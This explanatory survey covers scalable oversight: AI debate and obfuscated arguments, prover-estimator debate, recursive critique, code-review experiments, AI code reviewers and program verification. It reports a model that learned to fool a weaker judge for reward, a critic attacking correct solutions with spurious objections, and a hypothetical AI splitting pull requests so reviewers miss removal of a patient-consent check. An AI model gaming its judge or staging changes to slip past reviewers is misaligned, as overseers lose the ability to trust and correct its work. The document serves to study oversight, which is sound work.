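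Barnes and Christiano didn't think this argument would defeat debate, since Bob could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They were more worried about the physics problems. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying, and there was no obvious way to distinguish these arguments from honest ones. However, they had not systematically tested whether other physicists could find the flaws.

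An honest debater may also need a long argument. An expert often knows an answer from experience, or through concepts that took years to learn. Explaining it to a lay judge who lacks those concepts might take hundreds of necessary steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) adds that such an explanation can be far too long for an AI system to write out, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

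Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust debate only for arguments that are small or robust. A small argument has few enough steps for random checks to find a single flaw. A robust one fails only if many of its steps are wrong. If 200 steps of a 1,000-step argument must be false for its conclusion to fail, ten random checks of a failed argument would find at least one flaw about 89 percent of the time. They believe many important decisions don't rest on either kind of argument.

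Iterated amplification has a similar weakness. If the person at the top splits a question into subquestions the model can't answer, the result may be wrong, and someone may have to work through the entire tree of subquestions to tell this split from a good one.

### Prover-estimator debate

In the debates described so far, Bob has to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement. Alice, the prover, answers a question and splits the argument for her answer into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and together. Alice then picks a subclaim she thinks he misjudged, says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in the same way. They continue until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly.

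At the end, Alice's score rises by the size of Bob's error if she has named its direction correctly, and falls by that amount if she has not. In earlier rounds, she is scored similarly on whether Bob's estimates for the parts of a claim agree with his previous estimate for the whole claim. The possible rewards grow each round, so an honest Alice still ends with a net gain if Bob lies early and is caught late.

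In the argument with 1,024 steps, Bob knows that F is false but doesn't know where the flaw is. When Alice splits the argument into two halves, he says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. She picks a half and splits it again, and he rates each quarter 75 percent likely to be true. After ten splits she reaches a single step, which he rates 1,023/1,024 likely to be true. If she says this probability is too low, a human checks the step and nearly always finds it true, and she gains 1/1,024. Once in 1,024 debates the step is false, and she loses 1,023/1,024. On average she gains nothing, so Bob has defeated her argument without finding the flaw.

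The main theorem covers honest and dishonest provers. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and splits the argument in a stable way, she earns on average at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

whatever Bob does. Here *d* is the number of rounds and *ρ* (the Greek letter rho) measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its parts. If Alice sometimes lies, there is a Bob who can hold her average reward to roughly this amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. He needs only moderately more computation than she does, provided that each split has few parts. Alice therefore does best by always telling the truth. The guarantee concerns averages, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular question.

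An argument is stable if small errors in its subclaims can cause only a small error in its conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion must change with probability at most *ρε*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that works according to two-thirds of the published studies. That majority disappears if a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong. If a random quarter of them is wrong each time, any one study has only a one-in-four chance of being wrong, but the majority always disappears, so *ρ* is 4 however many studies there are.

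A chain of reasoning in which every step is necessary is much less stable. If exactly one of 1,000 steps is wrong, each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the bad one, but the conclusion always fails, so *ρ* is 1,000. Splitting the chain in half ten times is no better than checking steps at random. Each split has a *ρ* of 2, and the number of debates needed before training gives a useful signal grows with *ρ^d*, where *d* is the number of levels of splitting. Here *ρ^d* is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If an argument instead has ten subclaims at each of three levels, and *ρ* is still 2, the figure is 8 for the protocol and 1,000 for random checks. But the theorem's limit on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where *q* is the number of subclaims in a split, and with ten subclaims that factor is about a billion.

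If Alice has only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects it even when it is sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe choice, because the protocol can't distinguish sound unstable arguments from obfuscated ones. Rejecting both stops a dishonest Alice from benefiting from obfuscation, but the protocol can still reject the long honest arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in a form that a computer can check, and use the protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Nobody yet knows how many practical questions have stable arguments.

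The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected it, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. Even the corrected theorem shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The proof constructs him using the true answers at every step, which nobody could do for a question whose answer is unknown, so developers would have to find him through training.

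### Training the debaters

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train such a pair, using small open models (one to eight billion parameters) on multiple-choice questions about long passages. Stronger models replaced the human judge at the end of each debate. The estimator's predictions did not improve steadily, and the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero. In a sample debate, the estimates remained close to 50 percent, and the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support.

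Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn through ordinary training. The models may also have been too weak. If a prover can't write relevant subclaims, the split has already failed before the estimator judges them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also used shallow trees and included no deliberately obfuscated arguments, so it didn't test the problem the protocol was meant to solve.

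A simpler form of debate has worked better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge that assigned rewards. When the judge was given only the solutions, the model learned to fool it, and rewards kept rising after accuracy had peaked at 72.6 percent and begun to fall. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticize each solution before the judge decided. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between that result and training without debate.

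The gain in peak accuracy is small. Avoiding the later decline matters more in practice, because a developer without the correct answers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

The result depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. Without a limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. Brown-Cohen and Kenton write in a post about the experiment that, even with the limit, Bob used bold type and capital letters and announced catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. His reward depends only on getting the solution rejected, so he has a reason to attack correct solutions too. A word limit reduces this problem but may also keep him from explaining a subtle mistake.

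Kenton and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, although the solutions still became more accurate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), found that debate did better than consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge could read every solution in full, so we can't tell from the results how debate would work on an argument too long to read.

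### Critiques of critiques

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* that judging a critique may be easier than writing one, because the critique has already identified the important steps. In their experiments, two people answered a multiple-choice question. Others then compared the two answers and wrote critiques that included their own answers. At the next level, people compared two of these critiques, and so on.

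On school mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 66.3 percent for first answers to 82.5 percent for critiques, 90.6 percent for critiques of critiques, and 93.8 percent for critiques one level higher. Much of the gain came from having more people work on each question. A vote among seven first answers, which took about as much work as the highest level, was right 85.9 percent of the time. The highest level still did better, but there were only 64 questions, so its lead over the level below was just two questions.

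The pattern was weaker when people judged answers and critiques written by AI models. On harder mathematics questions, people working alone were right 43.8 percent of the time. Their accuracy rose to 68.8 percent with answers from the larger of two models and 70.3 percent with its critiques. At the next level it fell to 65.6 percent, and it also fell at that level with the smaller model.

Debate follows a single disputed branch of an argument and leaves the rest unread. In recursive critique, people at every level can see the question, both answers and all the earlier critiques, so each level has more to read than the last. This is manageable for an exam question, and a disagreement between two critics shows the next person where to look. But if two critics read an argument of 1,000 steps and both miss the false one, their critiques won't help the next person find it.

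## Code review: smaller changes and where reviewers look

Programmers routinely check one another's work in pieces through code review. A developer who wants to change a shared program submits the changed lines with a short description. A colleague reads them, comments, and either accepts the change or sends it back. On the code-hosting site GitHub, developers call such a proposal a pull request.

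The usual advice is to keep pull requests small and put unrelated changes in separate ones. A reviewer can follow fifty lines more easily than five hundred, but may still miss faults in a change that is pleasant to read.

Data from past projects doesn't clearly support the advice to keep changes small. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects. It counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request to change that file had a description containing a word such as "fix" or "error". By this measure, more than 60 percent of files had a missed bug in pull requests covering two or three files, 35 percent in those covering ten, and more than 59 percent in the largest.

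The measure is crude, though. It labels 57 percent of the files as buggy, and a developer who writes "fix" may be correcting something that has nothing to do with the earlier change. A two-file change may also be a hurried repair to code that was already causing trouble, in which case its small size isn't what made it risky. An experiment can avoid these problems by giving everyone the same code.

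### One change or two

*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 12 professional developers and 16 students. Participants first added three features to a Java version of an arcade game, about 3,000 lines long, to get to know the program. They then reviewed about 100 lines of changes in seven files. Some of these lines programmed the behaviour of one enemy, and the others moved code that all the enemies used into one shared place.

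Half of the participants received everything as one pull request, and the other half received two, one for each purpose. The researchers had planted three faults, so the 14 people in each group could have made at most 42 correct detections in total.

| | One pull request | Two pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 |
| Sound code reported as faulty | 6 | 1 |
| Other improvements suggested | 7 | 19 |
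| Average time | 14 min 13 s | 13 min 22 s |

Splitting the change didn't help people find faults. The difference between 20 and 17 could easily be chance, and with so few participants the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit. The fall in false reports is statistically significant, but it rests on only seven reports. In screen recordings, participants with two pull requests more often opened related files to see how the code was used before they commented, which may explain why they made fewer false reports.

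They also rated the changes as better structured but scored no higher on questions about what the changes were for. So in this experiment, splitting the changes made the review more pleasant and somewhat more careful, but no more effective at its main purpose.

One likely explanation is that both groups had to read the same 100 lines. The split showed which lines belonged together but not which were wrong. Only one of the 28 participants found the third fault, so splitting the change didn't remove whatever made that fault hard to see.

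Larger changes might benefit more from being split, since 100 lines is not much to read. An earlier experiment by Tao and Kim, which di Biase and colleagues cite, was more favourable to splitting changes. Students did better on review tasks when the changes were separate, and took about as long.

### The last file on the list

Most review tools list the altered files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether this order affects what reviewers find. They asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change of five short files, without telling them that two of the files contained a bug.

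One bug was in a shop's discount rule. Customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get 10 percent off, but the code gave the discount only to those above level 2. The other was a missing instruction in the shipping cost calculation, which doubled the price of deliveries to the UK. The researchers put the discount file first and the shipping file last for about half of the participants, and swapped the two files for the rest.

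| Reviewers who found the bug | File listed first | File listed last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount bug | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Shipping bug | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Far fewer people found the discount bug when it was at the end of the list, even though it was the same bug in the same 46 lines. The difference for the shipping bug is too small to rule out chance. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Nearly three-quarters of them believed that the discount bug's position had not affected whether they found it.

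All five files were short, but that alone didn't ensure that people read each one with equal care. If every file had its own pull request, each would be first in its list, but a reviewer with five requests would still read one of them last.

On real projects, too, later files receive fewer comments. Fregnan and colleagues found this in 138 Java projects on GitHub, even after allowing for factors such as the number of added lines. Rahman and colleagues estimate that each additional file in a pull request lowers the odds of a comment on any given file by about 8.7 percent. But the effect on quality seems small. By their crude measure, the rate of missed bugs rose only from 56.7 percent for the first file to 61.5 percent for the thirtieth.

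### Telling reviewers what to look for

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) deliberately directed reviewers' attention, which an alphabetical list does by accident. They gave 150 people, most of them software engineers, 160 lines of Java code for registering users on a website. The code had two security flaws. It wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file when the database reported an error, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, which attackers have long been able to break.

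Some participants received no special instructions, while the others learned that the researchers were interested in security problems. Some of this second group also had to work through a checklist, either a general one with 22 items or one with seven items chosen to suit this code.

| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
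| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with the general checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with the tailored checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

The instruction roughly tripled the detection rate for the MD5 flaw and raised the rate for the other flaw from almost zero to nearly half. Braz and colleagues summarize this as an eightfold increase, which refers to the odds of detection rather than the percentage.

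The instruction changed what people looked for as they read, without telling them where the flaws were or that there were any. One participant who hadn't received it said they had read for structure and readability instead of security. The AI agents in BountyBench also found more flaws when researchers told them which type to look for.

Neither checklist led to a significant further improvement. Many participants who still missed the MD5 flaw said they lacked the knowledge to recognize it, and a reminder to check the encryption method can't help someone who doesn't know which methods are safe. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both flaws.

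A reviewer can't concentrate on security, speed, rounding errors and time zones all at once, so somebody has to decide which problems a change is likely to have. Because everyone in the experiment reviewed flawed code, we also can't tell how many false alarms the instruction would cause in code without flaws.

### Two correct changes that fail together

Splitting can also hide a fault. Suppose a clinic's program has a function that emails test results to patients after checking that they have agreed to receive results by email. Only the doctors' screen uses this function, and it makes the same check first. Ana notices the duplicate and removes the check from the function. In a separate pull request, Ben adds a nightly job that emails all new results, and he relies on the function to make the check.

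Ana's reviewer confirms that the doctors' screen still checks for consent. Ben's reviewer opens the function, which doesn't include Ana's change yet, and finds the check there. Both are right to approve. But once both changes are in the program, the nightly job emails results to patients who refused. Ana and Ben altered different files, so the software that merges their work gives no warning.

If Ben wrote an automated test with a patient who had refused, it would pass on his version and fail on the merged one. Rerunning every test after each merge would therefore catch this fault, provided somebody had thought to write the test. A single reviewer who read both changes together would also have a fair chance of noticing that one removes what the other needs.

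The advice to separate unrelated changes works only if somebody knows which changes are unrelated. In the arcade game experiment, the researchers split the changes themselves, and they knew the purpose of every line. Di Biase and colleagues expect that developers could split their own changes with little effort, but they didn't measure this.

Authors often mix several purposes in one submission, such as renaming things while fixing a bug. Herzig and Zeller called the results tangled changes in 2013. Professional developers have asked for tools that separate them automatically, and researchers have built several. Such a tool has to infer the author's purposes from the altered lines. One clue is whether an altered line uses a function that another altered line defines. But if Ana also renames a function that 40 files use, this clue connects all 40 files, whatever else she changed in them.

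It also matters to an overseer whether the author can be trusted to split up the change. An AI system that writes a large change and divides it into pull requests decides which lines a reviewer will see together. It could submit Ana's change one week and Ben's the next to try to remove the consent check without anyone noticing.

### Models as reviewers

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticize code that ChatGPT had written. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested it partly on bugs that paid contractors had planted. It caught substantially more of these bugs than other contractors did, even though those contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. When the errors were ChatGPT's own, judges preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time.

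CriticGPT also invented more bugs and raised more trivial objections than people did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false claim. Contractors who edited the model's critiques removed some of the false claims and still caught about as many bugs as the model alone.

The programs in these tests were usually short, and each was a single file. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that a real bug may be spread over many lines and be hard to locate or explain, and that they did not investigate such bugs. A contractor who plants a bug in a short program has to put it in a specific place, so planted bugs rarely resemble the one Ana and Ben created together.

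More recent tests use changes from real projects. In *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), eight models reviewed 350 pull requests, and each raised between 15 and 31 percent of the issues that human reviewers had raised. All eight did worse when they were given information about the surrounding code along with the altered lines, even though the longest input was only about 2,500 tokens. The test gave no credit for any real problems that a model found and the human reviewers missed.

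Pull requests later found to have introduced a bug give a firmer standard. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI reviewers would have caught the bugs in 174 such pull requests from Python projects. The best systems, based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, caught about a third. Both models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026. Every model tested did better when asked to criticize and revise its own review.

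The commercial reviewer Gemini Code Assist caught only 8 percent of the bugs, although 78 percent of its comments were useful. A team that judged it by its comments would probably be satisfied and wouldn't know what it had missed. Human reviewers can give the same misleading impression, since di Biase's participants who were given two pull requests made more suggestions but didn't find more faults.

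*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested newer models and also measured false alarms. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 90 repairs that AI agents had written for Django, a toolkit for building websites. All 90 had passed the project's usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The model could read the whole program and run its own tests.

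At its high effort setting, Opus accepted 25 of the 55 wrong repairs and rejected two of the 35 correct ones. At low effort it accepted 37 wrong repairs and also rejected two correct ones. Shen and colleagues estimate that about one in six such repairs is wrong in practice. At that rate, about 167 of every 1,000 repairs would be wrong, and the high setting would accept about 76 of them while rejecting about 48 correct ones. That makes it a useful filter at 12 cents a review, but its approval does not prove that a repair is right.

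Opus may have done better than these figures suggest. For 32 of the 55 wrong repairs, the bug report may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked for, so accepting them could have been reasonable. But Opus seemed to have memorised many of the official repairs during training, which it couldn't do for new code. Two of the three researchers work for a company that uses an AI reviewer in its own product.

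The largest collection of evidence is *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), which analysed more than 500,000 pull requests that AI tools had reviewed. It counted a suggestion as useful if the developer acted on it, and an issue as missed if the developer addressed it but the tool had not raised it. Experts examined 150 of the tools' comments and judged that 61 percent pointed out a real issue. Some of the researchers work for companies that sell AI coding tools.

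Counting developers' actions leaves out any fault that neither the tool nor the developer noticed. A more careful search still misses some. Zhang and colleagues also used 50 pull requests in which experts had listed the issues by hand, and every new pass over those pull requests turned up real issues that the previous one had missed. Nobody knows how many faults a real change contains, so a measured detection rate depends partly on who made the list.

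### Reviewing code that AI wrote

AI agents now write so many pull requests that reviewers' time is limited even when each change is easy to read. According to GitHub figures that Zhang and colleagues cite, pull requests on the site rose by 23 percent in 2025, while review comments rose by less than half a percent. The average pull request therefore received about 18 percent fewer comments than the year before.

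Many changes seem to receive no human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests that AI agents had submitted to popular projects. Of these, 61 percent had no recorded review, and agents wrote 72 percent of the comments on the rest. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment. But in data that Zhang and colleagues collected, more than half of the accepted pull requests that an AI tool had reviewed show no human comment or further change after that review.

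When people do review AI-written code, they tend to take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-written code than human-written code. However, a different study, cited in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), found that agents' pull requests were larger than people's and were accepted sooner on average.

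Both can be true if developers accept many of the agents' changes quickly and struggle with the others. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports such a pattern in 33,707 pull requests by agents. Developers accepted 28 percent almost immediately, while a minority took a great deal of reviewers' attention. Agents often abandoned their work when reviewers gave them subjective feedback.

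Simple features such as the size of the change and the types of file it altered were enough to predict which pull requests would take a lot of work. The researchers' model ranked pull requests before review began, and its top fifth included 69 percent of these. A maintainer could use such a ranking to decide where to spend time, much as Anthropic's model rated files before searching them for security flaws. But the ranking predicts how much work a pull request will cause, not how likely it is to be wrong. Ana's change removes one duplicate check from one file, and a ranking based on size would probably put it near the bottom.

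## Program verification: easy checks and hard annotations

Program verification aims to prove that a program does what it should for every allowed input, whereas code reviewers can miss faults and tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try. The programmer writes a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do, and adds annotations that state what is true at particular points in the code. A tool called a verifier then splits the proof into small logical checks and carries them out automatically. These checks are usually easy because the programmer has already done much of the thinking when writing the annotations.

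### One loop in full

This program adds up the whole numbers below n:

```
s = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    s = s + i
    i = i + 1
```

The specification is that if n is a whole number and at least 0, the program finishes with s = n(n − 1)/2. Running the program for a million values of n wouldn't prove that it meets the specification, because there are always more values to try.

To prove it, a verifier needs a loop invariant, which is a statement that is true before the first pass through the loop and after every pass. A good one here is that s = i(i − 1)/2 and i ≤ n. These are the values for n = 4:

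| | Before the loop | After pass 1 | After pass 2 | After pass 3 | After pass 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| s | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The proof now takes three checks:

1. The invariant holds at the start. Both s and i are 0, and 0 × (0 − 1)/2 = 0. Since n is at least 0, i ≤ n.
2. Each pass preserves it. If s = i(i − 1)/2 before a pass, the new s is i(i − 1)/2 + i, which equals (i + 1)i/2. That is what the formula gives for the new i, which is i + 1. The pass happens only if i < n, so i + 1 ≤ n.
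3. It gives the right answer at the end. The loop stops only when i is at least n. The invariant says that i is at most n, so i = n and s = n(n − 1)/2.

A separate check shows that the loop does stop, because n − i falls by one on every pass and can't go below zero.

These checks take only school algebra, and together they cover every n. They fail if the invariant leaves out something important. Without i ≤ n, for example, the third check fails, because the loop might have stopped with i greater than n.

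A statement such as s ≥ 0 can also be true throughout the loop and still be useless. It fails the second check by itself because it doesn't rule out a negative i. Adding i ≥ 0 fixes that, but the third check still fails because s ≥ 0 allows a final answer of 5 as well as 6. If we asked people to judge each annotation only by whether it was true, they would correctly approve s ≥ 0, even though it wouldn't help complete the proof.

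### What undecidability implies

Replacing n with i in the claim about the final result is a standard trick, and it produces most of this loop's invariant. Many loops have no such shortcut, and no method can find a suitable invariant for all of them.

To see why, suppose we want to prove that a loop never stops. A suitable invariant exists only if the loop does run forever, and in that case a complete description of the states it can reach would serve as one. So an algorithm that always found a suitable invariant, or correctly reported that none existed, could determine whether any given program stops. No algorithm can do that for every program, a result that goes back to Alan Turing, so computer scientists call the problem undecidable.

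This rules out any automatic method that always works. It doesn't show that invariants are hard to find for the programs people actually write, because programmers usually have some reason to think their loops will work. It also doesn't show that people have an advantage over machines, since people have no such method either.

The small checks can be undecidable too if they involve complicated arithmetic. A verifier sometimes fails to confirm a true check, and the programmer then has to add an intermediate fact, called an assertion, to help it.

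### Invariants in an operating system

The best-known large example of program verification is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what all other programs can do. The seL4 project proved that the kernel's C code behaves exactly as specified. To do this, its developers had to prove many invariants, which the project's website describes as properties that are always true while the kernel runs.

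Many of these invariants sound obvious. For instance, no two kernel objects overlap in memory, and no linked list loops back on itself. In a review of the 2009 paper on the project, Lin reports that proving the code preserved such invariants took 80 percent of the effort spent on refinement, the part of the proof that connects the specification to the code.

That 80 percent covers all the work the invariants caused, so it doesn't show how much of that work was finding them. Every operation in the kernel has to preserve every invariant, so 100 operations and 50 invariants would require 5,000 small proofs. If one invariant turned out to be too weak, the developers would have to strengthen it and check all 100 operations again.

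The developers could also change the kernel to make it easier to verify. Klein and colleagues (2009) found that this improved the design and surprisingly often didn't conflict with good performance. In 2017, Klein and colleagues still considered verification expensive and hard to extend to larger systems. They wrote that even fully automatic provers needed a lot of input from users, such as invariants.

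### Assumptions about the other components

Another way to verify a system is to have a program called a model checker explore every state the system can reach. This quickly becomes impractical as the system grows. A system of ten components with ten states each can have up to ten billion combined states, and each additional component can multiply that by ten.

One component often works properly only if the others do, which complicates the obvious remedy of checking each one separately. Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues give a small example in *Learning to divide and conquer* (2008). One component accepts an item, sends it to a second, and waits for an acknowledgement before accepting another. The second outputs the item and sends the acknowledgement. The system should alternate between accepting an item and outputting one.

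The first component can't guarantee this alone, because the second might acknowledge an item without outputting it. But we can prove that the system alternates if we assume that the second component outputs each item once before acknowledging it. We can then check that assumption by examining the second component alone. This method is called assume-guarantee reasoning, and its basic rule is:

If M₁ satisfies P whenever its surroundings satisfy A, and M₂ satisfies A, then M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P.

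Here *M₁* and *M₂* are the components, *P* is the property to prove, and *A* is the assumption. Finding *A* is much like finding a loop invariant. If the assumption is too weak, it won't be enough to prove *P*, and if it is too strong, *M₂* won't satisfy it. An assumption that describes *M₂* in full detail will work if *P* is true, but then checking *M₁* under it is about as much work as checking the whole system. In *You assume, we guarantee*, Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) had hoped that this kind of reasoning would help with large verification problems, but they found that success depended critically on constructing suitable simplified descriptions of the components.

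For years, people had to write the assumptions by hand. Păsăreanu and colleagues developed a way to learn them automatically. Their program generates an assumption, checks both components against it, and uses any failure to improve the next one. This let researchers test how often splitting a system makes it easier to verify.

### Trying every split in two

Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008), in *Breaking up is hard to do*, tried every way of dividing each system in a set into two parts, using two verifiers. The number of splits grows quickly with the number of components, and a system with ten components has 511. The researchers then enlarged the systems by repeating some of the tasks in them, to see whether splitting would let the verifiers handle systems too large to verify whole.

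It did so "in only a few cases", and even then the largest systems were only a few sizes bigger. In the first version of the study, from 2006, Cobleigh and colleagues called the result discouraging and said it raised doubts about the usefulness of assume-guarantee reasoning. They had tried every two-way split, so an unlucky choice of split can't explain the result, though dividing the systems into more than two parts might have worked better.

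Păsăreanu and colleagues, who include Cobleigh, describe the 2006 results more favorably. The study checked 13 properties of two systems, a model of a gas station and a graphical user interface. They write that splitting the system worked better than checking it whole for most of these properties, but much worse for others. Both descriptions can be right if splitting often reduced the work of a check but rarely made it feasible to check a larger system.

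For their own experiments, Păsăreanu and colleagues deliberately chose some of the properties that had gone badly and added a model of flight software for NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers. In this model, several users compete for shared resources, and the software must never let the rover drive and communicate at the same time.

| Users in the rover model | Time to check the whole system | Time to check the components separately |
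|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| 3 | 0.1 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| 4 | 1.5 seconds | 13.7 seconds |
| 5 | 27.7 seconds | 35.2 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 91.8 seconds |

Splitting was slower until the whole system became too large to check. It was also slower at every size tested for the gas station and the user interface, though it might have been faster on larger versions.

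The good result for six users depended on a technique that kept the assumptions small by leaving out irrelevant actions. Without it, the split check failed to finish even with three users. The researchers also compared all possible orders of the components to find a favorable one. Some large systems had too many orders to compare, so they reused the order that had worked for a smaller version. They chose the orders offline, so the times in the table probably don't include that work.

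A well-chosen split can help far more than this. In *Recomposition* (2024), Dardik, Porter and Kang checked a protocol that lets several databases agree on whether to complete a transaction. With ten databases, a standard model checker had examined over 48 million states after an hour without finishing. When they divided the protocol into four components, the check took 92 seconds and never needed more than 261,002 states. Regrouping the components could make it faster still.

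Dardik and colleagues point out that most papers on this kind of verification assume somebody has already chosen the components, and that attempts to automate the choice have had limited success. A bad choice can make checking the parts slower than checking the whole. Their tool uses rules of thumb to pick a few promising groupings and runs them in parallel. Metzler (2010), in *Decomposition for Compositional Verification*, uses similar rules to rank splits, preferring parts that are similar in size and, as Simon advised, exchange little information.

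Written assumptions can also catch faults that separate reviews miss. If the specification of the clinic's email function had required a check for patients' consent, a verifier would have rejected Ana's change. But somebody would have had to write that requirement down. Kanig, Chapman and colleagues note in *Explicit Assumptions* that developers almost never verify a whole program, so an assumption about the unverified part can go unchecked.

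### An untrusted author and a simple checker

Verification may just move the hard work to whoever writes the annotations, but the person who relies on the proof doesn't have to do that work or trust whoever did. The three checks on the loop give the same result whether the invariant came from a professor, a lucky guess or a dishonest AI model. Someone who could never have found the invariant can still run the checks, just as someone who could never have found 83 can confirm that it divides 8051.

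Most of the overseers discussed so far had to worry about what a capable worker might leave out. A consultant, for example, can win over a judge by hiding relevant evidence. In program verification, leaving i ≤ n out of the invariant only makes the third check fail. A bad annotation wastes time, but it can't make a sound verifier accept a false claim. The paper on prover-estimator debate recommends computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims.

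A checker also makes repeated attempts much more useful. Voting fails when a model usually makes the same bad proposal, but with a checker, one good proposal is enough. If a model finds a good invariant 30 percent of the time, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed about 97 percent of the time.

A program that checks a proof can be much simpler than the person or program that wrote it. Lean, a programming language in which people also write mathematical proofs, uses a small program called a kernel to check every step. Other programs can check the same proof independently, which matters because a kernel can have faults. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, mentions a bug that affected Lean's soundness, meaning its ability to reject every invalid proof.

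Simple checks can still require a lot of computing. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an internal Anthropic model completed a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. When the blog's author, who had been working on a different formal proof of the theorem, tried to check it, an ordinary computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent the author a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled.

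### How well models write the hard part

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could write programs along with proofs that the programs were correct. They call this vericoding, in contrast to vibe coding, where a person describes a program in ordinary words and accepts what the model writes. Their benchmark has 12,504 formal specifications in three languages.

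Dafny and Verus (a tool for Rust) prove many of the small checks automatically once the author has supplied invariants and assertions. In Lean, the author usually has to guide the proof in more detail. Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models on the specifications that had passed their quality checks. Each model had five attempts at most tasks and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure. The table leaves out a separate group of 4,006 Lean tasks with weaker specifications.

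| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The last column counts a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it. This is fair here because the verifier identifies the successful attempts, so a user could run all nine models and get these results. It would normally be unfair, because a user wouldn't know which answer to accept.

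The models wrote the code easily but had more trouble with the proofs, especially with adding invariants and assertions in Dafny and Verus. The scores for the three languages aren't directly comparable. Dafny lets integers grow without limit, as in the loop above, while Verus has to account for the limited size of integers in computer memory. If the loop stores s as a 32-bit signed integer, the formula fails at n = 65,537 because the total no longer fits. Bursuc and colleagues also think the models had trained mainly on Lean proofs about mathematics rather than code.

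An older test, DafnyBench, gives a model 782 working programs and asks it to supply only the missing annotations. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) distinguishes this task from vericoding, where the model must also write the program. The best result on DafnyBench was 68 percent in June 2024. Just over a year later, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 89 percent, and at least one of the models that Bursuc and colleagues tested solved almost 97 percent. Some of the programs came from public code on GitHub, so the models may have seen the original annotations during training.

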